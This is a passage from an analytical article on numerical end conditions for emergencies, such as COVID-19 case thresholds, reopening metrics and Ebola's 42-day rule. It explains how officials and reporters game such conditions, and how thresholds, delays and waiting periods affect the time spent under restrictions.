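# Numerical end conditions for emergencies and how they are gamed

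## What a numerical end condition is and why it invites gaming

An end condition is a rule, fixed in advance, for when an emergency measure stops. Under a numerical end condition, the measure stops when a figure, such as new infections per 100,000 people or the share of hospital beds that are free, crosses a stated threshold. Many governments published such rules during the COVID-19 pandemic.

On March 4, 2021, Ohio Governor Mike DeWine promised to lift the state's public health orders, including the mask mandate, once Ohio fell to 50 coronavirus cases per 100,000 people over two weeks. He called the goal "very doable", the Associated Press (2021) reported. The rate had fallen from 731 in early December to 445 in early February and 179 on the day he spoke. But by mid-April it was back at 200, by DeWine's numbers in The Ironton Tribune's *DeWine announces end date for health orders* (2021).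 On May 12, with the rate at 123, he announced that most of the orders would end on June 2 whatever the count. The Vindicator's *DeWine to lift health orders* (2021) reported that he "didn't say why he changed his mind". The likely reason, according to TribLive, was that legislators from his own party had passed a law, over his veto, that would let them cancel every mandate from June 23.

DeWine also said on May 12 that the rate was falling by two or three points a day. At that pace it would take another 24 to 37 days to reach 50, which meant a date between June 5 and June 18. On June 5 the governor announced a rate of 49.5 for the two weeks to June 4, according to News 5 Cleveland's *3 days after COVID health orders dropped, Ohio reaches original case threshold*. The orders had already ended on their set date three days earlier, so the threshold did not determine when they ended.

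### Why governments want a number

Many crises have no clear end. People can see floodwater recede, but an epidemic tails off over months and a terrorist threat may never visibly stop. Emergency powers also tend to outlast whatever prompted them. The national emergency that the United States declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001 is still in force, and Zhang (2026) reported its latest renewal in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. In City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, the legal scholar Michael McConnell argues that the executive power that grew out of those attacks has only expanded since.

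In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) wants Congress to start limiting these powers. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), he proposes short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by the courts. None of these sets a numerical threshold for the danger, and it is hard to say what one would be, such as how many foiled plots per year would show that the threat of 2001 is over. Epidemics are unusual because health agencies already count the danger, or something close to it, every day.

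Publishing the number is also attractive because outsiders can check the promise. The Vindicator compared 123 with 50 in two short sentences, and any reader could see that the governor had not kept to his rule.

The alternatives are a date and an official's judgement. Nobody can falsify a calendar, and people can plan around it: DeWine defended June 2 partly on the ground that it gave unvaccinated Ohioans time to get a shot. But the date arrives whether or not the danger has passed, and where an official can renew the measure at little cost, as with the post-9/11 emergency, it may end nothing. (A date can also stand behind a number as a backstop, so that the measure lapses if the threshold stays out of reach.)

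The journalist Tom Chivers, writing for UnHerd in April 2020, pointed out that metrics built for normal times quickly become outdated in a crisis. He described an American doctor who got a dozen emails telling him to complete six hours of recertification training while he was desperately hunting for protective equipment for his staff. Chivers concluded that in a crisis it may be best to trust the judgement of people making decisions locally, though he granted that nobody can run a health system without metrics. But when ending an emergency is left to judgement, the person judging usually holds the emergency powers, and the public has no stated standard to check the decision against.

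A numerical end condition has an advantage over a date because it follows the danger, and over a judgement because the public can check it. These advantages last only as long as the number reflects the danger, which depends on how people produce it.

### The five parts and who controls them

A numerical end condition has five parts, and different people usually control them.

| Part | What it is | In Ohio, 2021 | Who usually controls it |
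|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The number on which the end condition depends | New cases per 100,000 residents | Health advisers and the official who announces the plan |
| Measurement | The steps that turn illness into an official figure | Tests, laboratory reports, the state's tally | Laboratories, hospitals, local health offices |
| Threshold | The value at which the rule takes effect | 50 | A political leader, with advice |
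| Rule | How the indicator must meet the threshold, and what follows | Statewide, over two weeks; then all orders end | Whoever drafts the order or law |
| Decision | The act that actually ends the measure | The governor's announcement | The holder of the emergency power, sometimes a legislature or court |

Small differences in the wording of the rule matter. The Associated Press wrote that Ohio had to hit 50 cases per 100,000 "for two weeks", which sounds like a waiting period in which the figure must stay under the line for a fortnight. News 5 Cleveland wrote "over two weeks", which sounds like a running total. DeWine spoke of an average over a two-week period. If the rule was a waiting period, a first reading of 49.5 on June 5 would only have started the two weeks, but News 5 Cleveland treated it as meeting the goal.

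The decision can cancel the other four parts. In Ohio, the person who had made the promise could also replace it, so nobody needed to change a test result.

Most opportunities to game a numerical end condition arise in measurement. In *Statistics, lies and the virus*, Harford (2020) retells Stamp's Law, a warning named after the economist Josiah Stamp about governments that love to collect statistics and perform elaborate calculations on them. Harford argues that people too easily forget to ask where the figures came from. The figures for an end condition often come from the people it binds. The city that wants its restaurants open also runs the test sites, and the hospital that wants to resume ordinary surgery also reports how many intensive-care beds are full. This conflict of interest is the central difficulty with numerical end conditions, and better arithmetic does not remove it.

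Before most lockdowns had ended, Chivers predicted that everyone who tests and reports would face pressure to get the numbers below what he called the "magic line". He took his main illustration from David Manheim, a researcher who studies how metrics fail. Suppose American cities with no active cases may leave lockdown, but five new cases bring the restrictions back. Manheim asked whether a city that has found four cases would "push really hard" to test everyone it can, when one more positive result would close it again. The city could stay open without forging anything, by testing a little less energetically than it did the week before.

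The incentive to report a high or low number depends on what the number is used to decide. Chivers also imagined a hospital with 50 intensive-care beds that could convert another 12 for a short time, or treat 100 patients at a real stretch. If the health service gives spare resources to the hospitals with the least capacity, this hospital benefits from reporting 50. If restrictions end once enough beds are free, 100 starts to look like the honest figure. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) tells designers to ask who can change the data and whether the system gives them a reason to. He asks this about administrators as well as participants, which is the right approach for emergencies.

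### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws describe what happens to numbers under this kind of pressure. They arose from different problems, though people often treat them as one law.

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Britain had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will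 tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated this in its popular form, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

*Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry in Goodhart's own voice, describes the original law as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It also says that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it, so they may hold back when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. In an epidemic, the health minister who announced the threshold would want to announce that the country has reached it, and is therefore a poor choice to police regions that report too few cases.

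The social scientist Donald Campbell wrote that when a society leans more heavily on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, people come under more pressure to corrupt the figure, and the indicator is also more likely to "distort and corrupt" the very activity it was supposed to track. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. For instance, police departments under pressure over the share of crimes they solved could improve it by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had a culprit. Manheim thinks Campbell had the idea first, and says that Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, while Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail because the rules had changed. Campbell's law fits end conditions better because it covers both the distorted number and the damage to the work behind it. A city that tests less to keep its count down makes the count less accurate and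 also finds fewer of the people who ought to stay at home.

Joel Best's *How to Lie with Coronavirus Statistics* (2021) applies Campbell's law to the Trump administration's efforts to present COVID-19 statistics that would discourage restrictions on the economy and encourage reopening. Campbell's police officers were under pressure from their superiors, whereas in Best's case the pressure came from the government whose performance the figures measured. The economist Jeffrey Frankel described the same incentive on Econbrowser, writing that when everyone watches the official counts, politicians gain by testing less or by encouraging doctors to record some other cause of death. In a piece for the Belfer Center, Frankel quoted Trump's remark of May 2020, "If we didn't do any testing, we would have very few cases", and wrote that President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil cut testing as cases accelerated.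 Trump's remark is evidence of the motive but not of how far anyone changed the American numbers, and a single case study chosen to illustrate Campbell's law cannot establish how often the law holds.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the mechanism more precisely in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G, can see only a proxy M, and accepts every state of the world in which M is at or above a threshold c. In an epidemic, G is the true infection rate, M is the reported rate, and the inequality is reversed, so restrictions end when M falls to c or below. They identify four ways M can fail to reflect G.

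*Regressional* Goodhart arises from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, selecting places with low M also favors places whose error happened to be low, so luck partly determines which counties reopen first. Suppose a county's true rate is 55, the threshold is 50, and the weekly counting error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The county has about a 31 percent chance of reading below 50 in any one week and, if the weeks are independent, about a 77 percent chance of doing so at least once in four. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric.

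The harm from optimising a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum, M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between the measure M and the goal G. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common, and among the top values of M a better score goes with a worse G. Epidemic reporting probably has some errors of this second kind. For example, a laboratory that reports nothing for a week makes its county's rate look much lower than it is.

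*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values at which it no longer tracks what it is meant to measure. For example, a case count that followed infections well in a bad winter may stop following them at very low levels, when few people with a cough get tested.

In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. The epidemic equivalent is a lockdown that suppresses cases, so that a low count is a poor guide to what will happen once the lockdown ends.

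*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims, such as Manheim's city officials who test less when they have four cases. The second party can also exploit the other three variants. For example, a county that may choose which week's figure to submit can exploit regressional Goodhart by waiting for a week when random noise makes the figure favorable.

### Gaming, honest error and real improvement

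Gaming is any act, lawful or not, that changes the indicator or the rule without a matching change in the danger. This definition is deliberately wide enough to include a forged report, a week of reduced testing, and arguably DeWine's switch from a number to a date, which was lawful and publicly announced.

Honest error in a numerical end condition can do as much harm as gaming. *Interpreting epidemiological surveillance data* examined the test positivity rate, the share of tests that come back positive, using an agent-based model, which simulates many individual people, based on the Indian city of Pune. In the simulations positivity rose much earlier than the number of cases, so a lockdown tied to a positivity threshold stayed on longer than controlling the infection required, even though nobody in the model was cheating. *A novel benchmark for COVID-19 pandemic testing effectiveness* explains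 that positivity is also ambiguous, because a high rate can mean many infections or too few tests. Yet the World Health Organization suggested that it stay below 5 percent for at least two weeks before officials began to reopen.

The direction of an error like Pune's depends on the flaw in the measurement, which in this case favoured keeping restrictions too long. Gaming shifts the figure in the direction the reporter wants. An investigator can use this difference to tell the two apart by comparing many places with different incentives, but it helps little with one suspicious week in one city.

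The number may also have improved because things got better. Hospital targets have a longer record than emergency end conditions. New Zealand set a target of six hours for stays in emergency departments, and *Games People Play*, a commentary on how hospitals gamed it, calls gaming endemic. *Beyond Targets*, another commentary on the same research, points out that the studies which found perverse effects also found genuine improvements. A single figure can reflect both. A case rate might fall by 40 points, for example, with 30 points due to a real decline and 10 to less testing. Separating the two requires a second figure that is not part of the rule and that someone else collects, such as hospital admissions when the rule depends on cases. Even for hospitals, research into how gaming varies is rare, according to *Games People Play*.

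## Setting the threshold, the waiting period and the gap between on and off

Even when reporting is honest, a badly set end condition can lift restrictions just before infections surge again, or switch them on and off so often that nobody can plan. After picking an indicator, the designer still has to choose the threshold, the waiting period (how long the indicator must stay past the threshold before anything happens) and the gap between the level that starts a measure and the lower level that ends it. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to keep the boiler from starting and stopping every minute.

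### Two American reopening rules

Unlike Ohio's 2021 rule, which set a level, the federal criteria of spring 2020 specified only a direction. The White House announced them on April 16, 2020, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Is Beginning the Next Phase In Our Fight* (2020), and the full list is in the White House's *Opening Up America Again*. To enter the first of three phases, a state or region needed a "downward trajectory" over 14 days in reports of both influenza-like illness and COVID-like symptoms. It also needed a downward trajectory over 14 days in either documented cases or the share of tests that came back positive, provided in the latter case that the volume of tests was flat or rising. Its hospitals had to be treating all patients without crisis care and have a robust testing program for at-risk health workers. The state or region had to meet all these criteria again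 to enter the second phase and a third time to enter the third, each time with no evidence of a rebound. If each round needs its own 14 days, reaching the third phase takes at least six weeks.

The guidelines did not define "downward trajectory". It could mean a fall every day, a falling average, or a lower figure on day 14 than on day 1. The rule also set no maximum number of cases, so a state whose daily cases fell from 2,000 to 1,900 could pass while a state that hovered around 10 could not. Meeting the criteria had no automatic effect, because governors could tailor them to local circumstances and apply the phases at their discretion.

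Washington State wrote a tighter rule. Its plan, effective January 11, 2021, divided the state into eight regions. *Department of Health announces all regions will remain in Phase 1* (2021), released on January 8, said that a region must meet all four metrics to reach Phase 2. The table shows how the regions stood in the Washington State Department of Health's *Roadmap to Recovery Report* (2021) of January 22.

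| Metric | Needed for Phase 2 | Statewide figure | Regions that met it | Data ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the 14-day case rate | Fall of 10% or more | +19% | 0 of 8 | January 9 |
| Change in the 14-day rate of hospital admissions | Fall of 10% or more | −10% | 3 of 8 | January 16 |
| Occupied intensive-care beds, 7-day average | Below 90% | 81% | 7 of 8 | January 16 |
| Share of tests positive, 7 days | Below 10% | 10% | 4 of 8 | January 2 |

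On the January 22 figures, no region met more than two of the four metrics. The Puget Sound region missed the hospital metric with a fall of 9 percent. The department rounded every figure to a whole number before comparing it with the threshold, according to its *Methods for the Roadmap to Recovery Metrics* (2021), so a fall of 9.6 percent would have passed but a fall of 9.4 percent would not. Soon afterwards Governor Jay Inslee cut the requirement to any three of the four metrics, and two regions moved to Phase 2, according to a state release in Experience Chehalis' *Roadmap to Recovery update; Two regions to move into Phase 2* (2021). No region would have met the looser requirement on the January 22 figures, so the figures must have improved as well.

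A case rate that falls 10 percent every two weeks takes about 92 days to halve. A region can therefore meet a trend threshold and end its emergency while infection is still common, whereas one with low, steady cases has to stay in the emergency because its case rate isn't falling.

By April the department had switched to assessing individual counties by the levels of their indicators. Under the rule in *Healthy Washington* (2021), a county had to meet thresholds for both cases and hospital admissions to move forward a phase, but only one of them to stay where it was. This is also hysteresis, but it comes from the number of thresholds a county must meet rather than from two levels of one indicator. Lewis County was in Phase 3 with 8.7 hospital admissions per 100,000 in a week, while Pierce County was in Phase 2 with 6.4, presumably because Lewis had a lower case rate (145.8 over two weeks,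 against Pierce's 267.9). If intensive-care occupancy across the state rose above 90 percent, every county would drop back a phase.

Rates are a poor guide in very small places. Garfield County's single case came to 44.9 per 100,000, and the department judged counties with fewer than 50,000 people by plain counts instead. This could produce odd results. Lincoln County was in Phase 3 even though it had the highest case rate in the state, 461.5, based on 51 cases. It had no hospital admissions.

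### A worked example

If infections grow after reopening, the thresholds produce a cycle of closing and reopening. Suppose daily hospital admissions in a region double every 7 days when it is open and halve every 14 days when it is closed. The region closes when daily admissions reach 100 and reopens when they fall to 25. Going from 100 to 25 takes two halvings, or 28 days, and going back up takes two doublings, or 14 days, so the region is closed two thirds of the time.

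If the figures reach officials 7 days late, true admissions have already hit a new peak of 200 by the time officials read 100. On the way down, true admissions have already fallen to about 18 when officials read 25. Admissions now swing between about 18 and 200, which is three and a half doublings, and the cycle stretches to 49 days closed and 24.5 days open. The region still spends two thirds of its time closed.

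| On / off | Delay | Peak | Low point | Days closed | Days open | Average daily admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 25 | none | 100 | 25 | 28 | 14 | 54 |
| 50 / 12.5 | none | 50 | 12.5 | 28 | 14 | 27 |
| 100 / 25 | 7 days | 200 | 18 | 49 | 24.5 | 75 |
| 100 / 25 | 14 days | 400 | 12.5 | 70 | 35 | 112 |
| 100 / 100 | 7 days | 200 | 71 | 21 | 10.5 | 124 |

The share of time spent closed never changes because admissions have to fall in each cycle by the same factor they rose. If they double every *d* days while open and halve every *h* days while closed, a swing of *k* doublings takes *kd* days open and *kh* days closed, so the closed share is *h*/(*d* + *h*). Thresholds and delays affect only *k*. In this model, thresholds set the peak and the length of the cycle, and the total time under emergency depends on how fast the disease spreads and how well the closure works.

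Timothy Gowers derived the same result in March 2020 in *How long should a lockdown-relaxation cycle last?* Halving both triggers halves the infections without adding time in lockdown, so both should be as low as possible. But at very low triggers, the closures do far more damage than the disease. Gowers took this as a sort of reductio ad absurdum of the whole approach, because with so few cases, testing people and quarantining their contacts would probably be much less harmful than closing everything.

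His post also gives a formula for the average level of infection over a cycle, (*T* − *S*)/ln(*T*/*S*), where *T* is the on threshold and *S* the off threshold. With *T* at 100 and no delay, the average is 87 when *S* is 75, 72 when *S* is 50 and 54 when *S* is 25. A wider gap therefore means fewer admissions for the same peak and the same share of time closed. Gowers favored short cycles, within reason, and therefore a narrow gap, but he held the off threshold fixed and asked how far to raise the on threshold. Hospital capacity usually fixes the on threshold, and then the argument favors a wide gap. However, a wider gap makes each closure longer, 28 days with an off threshold of 25 against about 6 with one of 75.

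Modellers do not always include a gap between the on and off thresholds. *Containing a pandemic* (2020) has separate start and stop levels, and compares them to what engineers call a "lazy switch". Between the two levels, whether measures are in force depends on which level infections crossed last. *COVID-ABS* (2020) simulates a lockdown that starts when at least 5 percent of people are infected and ends when at most 5 percent are, so at exactly 5 percent the rule both imposes the lockdown and lifts it. In practice, late data would create a gap by accident, as the last row of the table shows, but a bad one, because most of it lies above the threshold.

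### The Imperial College triggers

The diagram that prompted Gowers's post came from the Imperial College study known as Report 9, which influenced British policy in March 2020. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, simulated two years of the epidemic in Great Britain, modelling each person in their household, school or workplace. Social distancing and school closure began when weekly new COVID-19 cases in intensive care passed an "on" trigger, and stopped when they fell to a quarter of that number. Other measures, such as isolating people with symptoms, stayed in place throughout.

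The results broadly match the simple arithmetic. With a basic reproduction number of 2.4, one case infects 2.4 others when nobody is immune or taking precautions. At that number and under the strictest package, raising the on trigger from 60 weekly cases to 400 increased deaths from 8,700 to 39,000 and peak demand for intensive-care beds from 1,200 to 4,900. The share of time under social distancing fell only from 78 to 71 percent. Faster spread changed that share much more, raising it from 61 percent at a reproduction number of 2.0 to 84 percent at 2.6 with the trigger at 100.

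Ferguson and colleagues also varied the off trigger from a quarter to three quarters of the on trigger. With an on trigger of 400, the higher setting raised deaths by 31 percent, from 39,000 to 51,000, and they reported no effect on the peak or on the share of time that measures were in force. Gowers's formula gives a rise of 29 percent with the worked example's growth rates and a three-week delay. The two figures are close partly by luck, because those growth rates are invented.

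The package without school closure was the exception, with peak demand at a reproduction number of 2.4 of around 10,000 beds whatever the trigger, about twice the number Britain could provide in a surge. A threshold can hold down the peak only if the measures it triggers make infections fall, and this package presumably did not reduce them enough.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator moves before the harm that the rule is meant to prevent, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Positive tests lead hospital admissions, and admissions lead the number of occupied intensive-care beds. That number is also slow to fall because patients stay in intensive care for some time, which Ferguson and colleagues assumed to be ten days. They estimated that a new measure would take two to three weeks to have a visible effect on hospital cases. They still used intensive-care cases as their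 indicator because testing was most complete for the sickest patients.

Modellers can avoid this choice by basing the trigger on the true number of infections, which nobody can see in real life. In *Effect of lockdown interventions to control the COVID-19 epidemic in India*, Sharma, Arya and colleagues (2020) considered testing in India too sparse to capture the true number, and did not try to match their simulation to the reported number.

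Slow paperwork can also use up an indicator's lead. In Washington, the health department needed up to 12 days after a swab to receive 90 percent of case reports, but only up to 4 days to collect and check hospital data. Its report of January 22 therefore used admissions to January 16 and cases only to January 9. The indicator that should have given a week's warning arrived a week behind. (The department waited because early counts are incomplete, which causes problems of its own.)

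Averaging adds more delay. If admissions double every week, a 14-day average runs about 6 days behind the current figure, and if they halve every fortnight it runs about 7 days behind. Officials use averages anyway because daily figures jump around.

Castillo-Laborde, de Wolff and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of event-triggered policies of nonpharmaceutical interventions based on epidemiological indicators*, measured how the choice of indicator affects time spent in lockdown. They simulated five years of the epidemic in Santiago, Chile, and tried four indicators: intensive-care patients and active cases, each either as a 14-day average or as the average daily change over 14 days. The same threshold started and ended the lockdown, but each period in or out of lockdown had to last at least 14 days. For each indicator, they looked for the threshold that would keep peak demand at 1,200 intensive-care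 beds, roughly what the city had in October 2020, and then counted the days in lockdown.

Basing lockdowns on average intensive-care occupancy gave the worst result, with 36 percent of the time spent in lockdown. The figure was 31 percent for average active cases, 29 percent for the change in intensive-care patients and 26 percent for the change in active cases. Because of delay, a lockdown based on average occupancy had to start at 253 beds to keep the peak from going above 1,200.

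The good scores for the change indicators need some caution. The intensive-care threshold was an average change of 0.4 patients a day, or a net rise of about six over the fortnight in a city of seven million. Chance alone could produce a rise that small, and the model does not include random variation. The ranking also did not hold in a second simulation, based on China. There, the change in detected infections went from best to worst, with lockdown in force 74 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the simple average of detected infections. Castillo-Laborde and colleagues suggest that when two indicators perform about equally, officials should prefer the hospital one, because its counts are more reliable.

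Because late data are dangerous, some researchers wanted to remove the trigger altogether. Scientific American's *The New Science of Lockdowns* argued for short lockdowns at fixed, predictable intervals, with careful use of data. Ferguson and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that triggers cope better with uncertainty than measures of fixed length. In the worked example, two weeks closed and one week open keep admissions level if admissions halve every 14 days during closure. If they take 21 days to halve, each three-week cycle ends 26 percent higher than it began, and after a year admissions are about 55 times what they were. A trigger would have kept the region closed for three quarters of the time. A fixed schedule is therefore safe only if somebody watches the numbers and is willing to change it, which makes it a slow trigger.

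### What a waiting period does

When infections are falling steadily, adding a waiting period has the same effect as lowering the threshold. If admissions halve every 14 days, reopening 14 days after they reach 50 is the same as reopening when they reach 25. *Infection dynamics of COVID-19 virus under lockdown and reopening* (2020) shows more generally that, under a severe lockdown, waiting a fixed number of extra days is equivalent to dividing the trigger by a fixed factor. The two rules differ when the decline is slower than expected. A threshold of 25 then keeps the region closed until admissions reach 25, whereas a 14-day wait ends while they are still above it.

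Some wait is clearly better than none. *Testing lockdown measures in epidemic outbreaks through mean-field models* (2023) simulated lockdowns of fixed length with rest periods between them. When a lockdown ended immediately after infections peaked, two or more days without distancing pushed infections above that first peak. When it lasted at least 10 days beyond the peak, the second peak stayed below the first. The White House's 14 days of decline is longer than that, but the 10-day figure comes from one model with one set of parameters.

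A waiting period also protects against chance, and does so more directly than a lower threshold. The county described earlier, with a true rate of 55 and a threshold of 50, had about a 77 percent chance of reading below 50 at least once in four weeks. Requiring two such weeks in a row lowers that chance to about 23 percent. But the same requirement delays reopening in counties whose true rate is already below the threshold. A county with a true rate of 45 would almost certainly read below 50 at least once in four weeks, but would still have a 23 percent chance of failing to do so two weeks in a row.

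Chance also affects the threshold for starting restrictions. In *A hospital demand and capacity intervention approach for COVID-19 in the UK*, Van Yperen, Campillo-Funollet and colleagues built a model for hospital planners in England. In the model, restrictions start when the number of COVID-19 patients passes an upper limit and end when it falls below a lower one. They calculated the highest upper limit that would keep hospitals within capacity, then reran the model with random variation. Even with a slowly spreading virus (a reproduction number of 1.3), about nine in ten runs went over capacity. Starting restrictions at 95 percent of the calculated limit prevented every breach in that case. With a reproduction number of 2, some runs went over even at 90 percent. The random version of the model tends to overestimate patient numbers somewhat, so it overstates how often hospitals go over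 capacity, but a limit with no safety margin is still too high.

### When thresholds do change the total time

The constant two-thirds share depends on several assumptions, and the larger models show what happens without them.

In the example, the number of infections keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In a real outbreak, when only a few people are still infected, the last chains of infection may die out by chance. *Infection dynamics of COVID-19 virus under lockdown and reopening* finds that a longer wait therefore makes a new outbreak less likely and reduces the total time in lockdown. The rule that an Ebola outbreak is over 42 days after the last case is also based on the hope that transmission has stopped completely. Where that is achievable, a very low threshold can end the emergency for good, and the calculations about cycles no longer apply.

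The example also has an endless supply of people to infect, whereas the epidemic modelled by Van Yperen and colleagues ends when enough people are immune. In their model, raising the lower limit from 2.5 to 75 percent of the upper one cut most closures from nearly four months to under one. Deaths changed much less, and not always in the expected direction. For England, with a reproduction number of 1.5, they were 1.22 percent of the population at the lowest setting, 1.31 percent when the lower limit was half the upper one, and 1.18 percent at the highest setting. In South East England, raising the lower limit from about 19 to 50 percent of the upper one reduced deaths from 1.17 to 1.00 percent of the population, because the earlier reopening led to a second closure, which happened to slow the epidemic just as immunity was about to stop it. Nobody could plan for that, since it depends on knowing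 how many people are already immune.

Growth rates and the effect of a closure also have to stay the same. In the example, every closure works at full strength from its first day. Castillo-Laborde and colleagues let the effect build up over 14 days, which acts like another delay. People may also become more careful before any order arrives, or tire of closures and ignore the third one. Ferguson and colleagues warned that spontaneous changes in behavior made their projections very uncertain.

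Finally, a share of time is an average over many cycles, and an emergency may not last that long. Suppose the region closes at 100 admissions and a vaccine will end the danger 42 days later. The region spends 28 of those days closed if the off threshold is 25, and all 42 if it is 12.5.

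## Ending an emergency because incidents have stopped

Some end conditions require a set time to pass without a new event. The best-known example is Ebola, where health authorities declare an outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. A threshold of zero avoids arguments about how many events are acceptable, but the designer still has to decide how long the period must last and from which day to count it. The detection rate, the share of real events that enter the official count, matters even more, because a place where nobody looks for cases will also report none.

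### The 42-day rule for Ebola

People who catch Ebola develop symptoms within 21 days, and the World Health Organization (WHO) waits twice that long, 42 days, before declaring an outbreak over. According to *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020), the count starts when the last known patient's blood tests negative for a second time or, if the patient has died, at the safe burial. Until then the patient could still infect a nurse or a relative. Anyone the patient infected should fall ill within the first 21 days, and the other 21 leave some room for a missed case.

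Health authorities have used similar rules for other diseases. Djaafara and colleagues list six months without a new case for yellow fever in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and seven weeks for cholera in South Sudan. The rule for meningitis in Nigeria was eight weeks with cases below a weekly threshold, presumably because cases there rarely fall to zero.

The day a count starts can matter as much as its length. In 2026 Uganda and WHO both counted 42 days for the same Ebola outbreak but reached end dates a month apart. Uganda had declared the outbreak on May 15 and confirmed 20 cases, 15 of them imported from the DRC. Its last new case came on June 21, and the last patient went home on July 16 after a second negative test. WHO's *Uganda begins countdown to end of Ebola outbreak* (2026) started the count that day. But on July 28 the health minister, Chris Baryomunsi, announced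 that Uganda was free of Ebola. He had counted from June 16, when the last Ugandan patient left the hospital. He said in allAfrica's *Uganda Declares End of 2026 Ebola Outbreak After 42 Days* (2026) that the later patient was a Congolese national who had entered the country hidden in a cargo truck and "had no contacts at all". The minister's 42 days therefore included a confirmed case on the fifth day.

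The ministry also said, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uganda declares itself free of Ebola after last patient was discharged* (2026), that the 42-day policy came from outbreaks unlike this one, whose source Uganda had fully documented. All identified contacts had completed 21 days in quarantine. *Uganda Finally Gets Ebola Clearance From Who* (Musoke, 2026) reports that the ministry accepted the 42 days as a safeguard where transmission is uncertain, but did not think a fixed interval should always be the only basis for a declaration.

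That is a reasonable position, and some of the modeling below supports it, but it has nothing to do with the last patient's nationality. Uganda's five locally acquired cases were among contacts and health workers linked to imported patients, and hospital staff looked after the Congolese man until July 16. If he had infected one of them near the end of his stay, that person could easily have had no symptoms on July 28. Starting the clock from a different patient brought the end forward by 30 days without changing the danger. That is gaming in the wide sense, even though the minister explained his choice in public.

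Officials had reasons to hurry. Some had opposed declaring an outbreak at all because of the damage to the economy, and the United States was still restricting travel from Uganda in August, according to allAfrica's *WHO Defends Uganda's Early Declaration of End to Ebola Outbreak* (2026). In the same article, WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, defended Uganda and said people should judge it by how well its response worked rather than by procedural timelines. WHO still kept to its own timeline and declared the end on August 27, as Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026) reported. No new cases had appeared between the two declarations. The early declaration did no visible harm, but one good outcome is not enough to estimate how large the risk was.

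Uganda's count also depended on imported cases, which it could not fully control. WHO had warned that one new imported case would put the count back to day zero, and the epidemic next door was growing. If infected travelers arrive at random at an average rate of *m* per day, the average wait until *T* days pass without an arrival is (e^(*mT*) − 1)/*m*. With one traveler every 30 days on average, a country waits an average of 92 days to complete a 42-day gap. With one every 10 days, it waits an average of 657 days, even if its hospitals isolate each traveler at once and nobody else falls ill.

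The reset also puts pressure on whoever handles the next suspected case. A positive test on day 41 erases 41 days of progress, compared with two days if it comes on day 2. During the West African epidemic, WHO said in a 2014 notice, reproduced by China CDC, that it was alarmed by reports of governments dismissing suspected imported cases as negative within hours, a speed it called impossible. Those governments were trying to avoid a first case, but a government late in a countdown faces much the same temptation.

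### Flare-ups after the declaration

WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola transmission in May 2015. The virus returned twice, and WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016) announced the end again on January 14, 2016, and warned that more flare-ups were expected. WHO's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015) first declared Guinea free of transmission on December 29, 2015. In March 2016, WHO marked the end of a flare-up in Sierra Leone. Ebola then returned to Guinea and Liberia, and Liberia began another 42-day count on April 29, according to WHO's *Liberia and Guinea discharge final Ebola patients in latest flare-up*.

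Djaafara and colleagues date four flare-ups to 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after a declaration. Each declaration followed a 42-day wait, so the flare-ups came 93 to 122 days after the wait began. Even a wait twice as long, 84 days, would have ended before any of them.

The 42 days cover Ebola's ordinary spread, in which a sick person infects someone who falls ill within three weeks. Survivors can also pass on the virus later, because some men can carry it in their semen for over a year, as PBS's *The Ebola public health emergency is over, WHO declares* explained. Guinea's 2021 outbreak was genetically linked to the West African epidemic that ended in 2016, according to Healio's *Last Ebola patients discharged in DRC, Guinea* (2021). No government could keep emergency measures in place for five years to rule out such a recurrence.

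WHO therefore recommends 90 days of heightened surveillance after the declaration, and all four of those flare-ups fell within that period. The restrictions end, but the detection rate stays high so that a flare-up stays small. WHO's director-general, by contrast, ends an international emergency by judgement, on the advice of a committee. When the emergency in West Africa ended in 2016, Guinea still had a recent cluster of five confirmed and three probable cases.

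### How much a silence proves

A small model shows what a silence is worth. Let *q* be the probability, before the silence begins, that the emergency is already over. If it is over, no events occur. If it isn't, suppose that events occur at random at an average rate of *r* per day, and that each has a probability *p*, the detection rate, of entering the count. Recorded events then arrive at a rate of *rp* per day, and the chance of recording none in *t* days is e^(−*rpt*). Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

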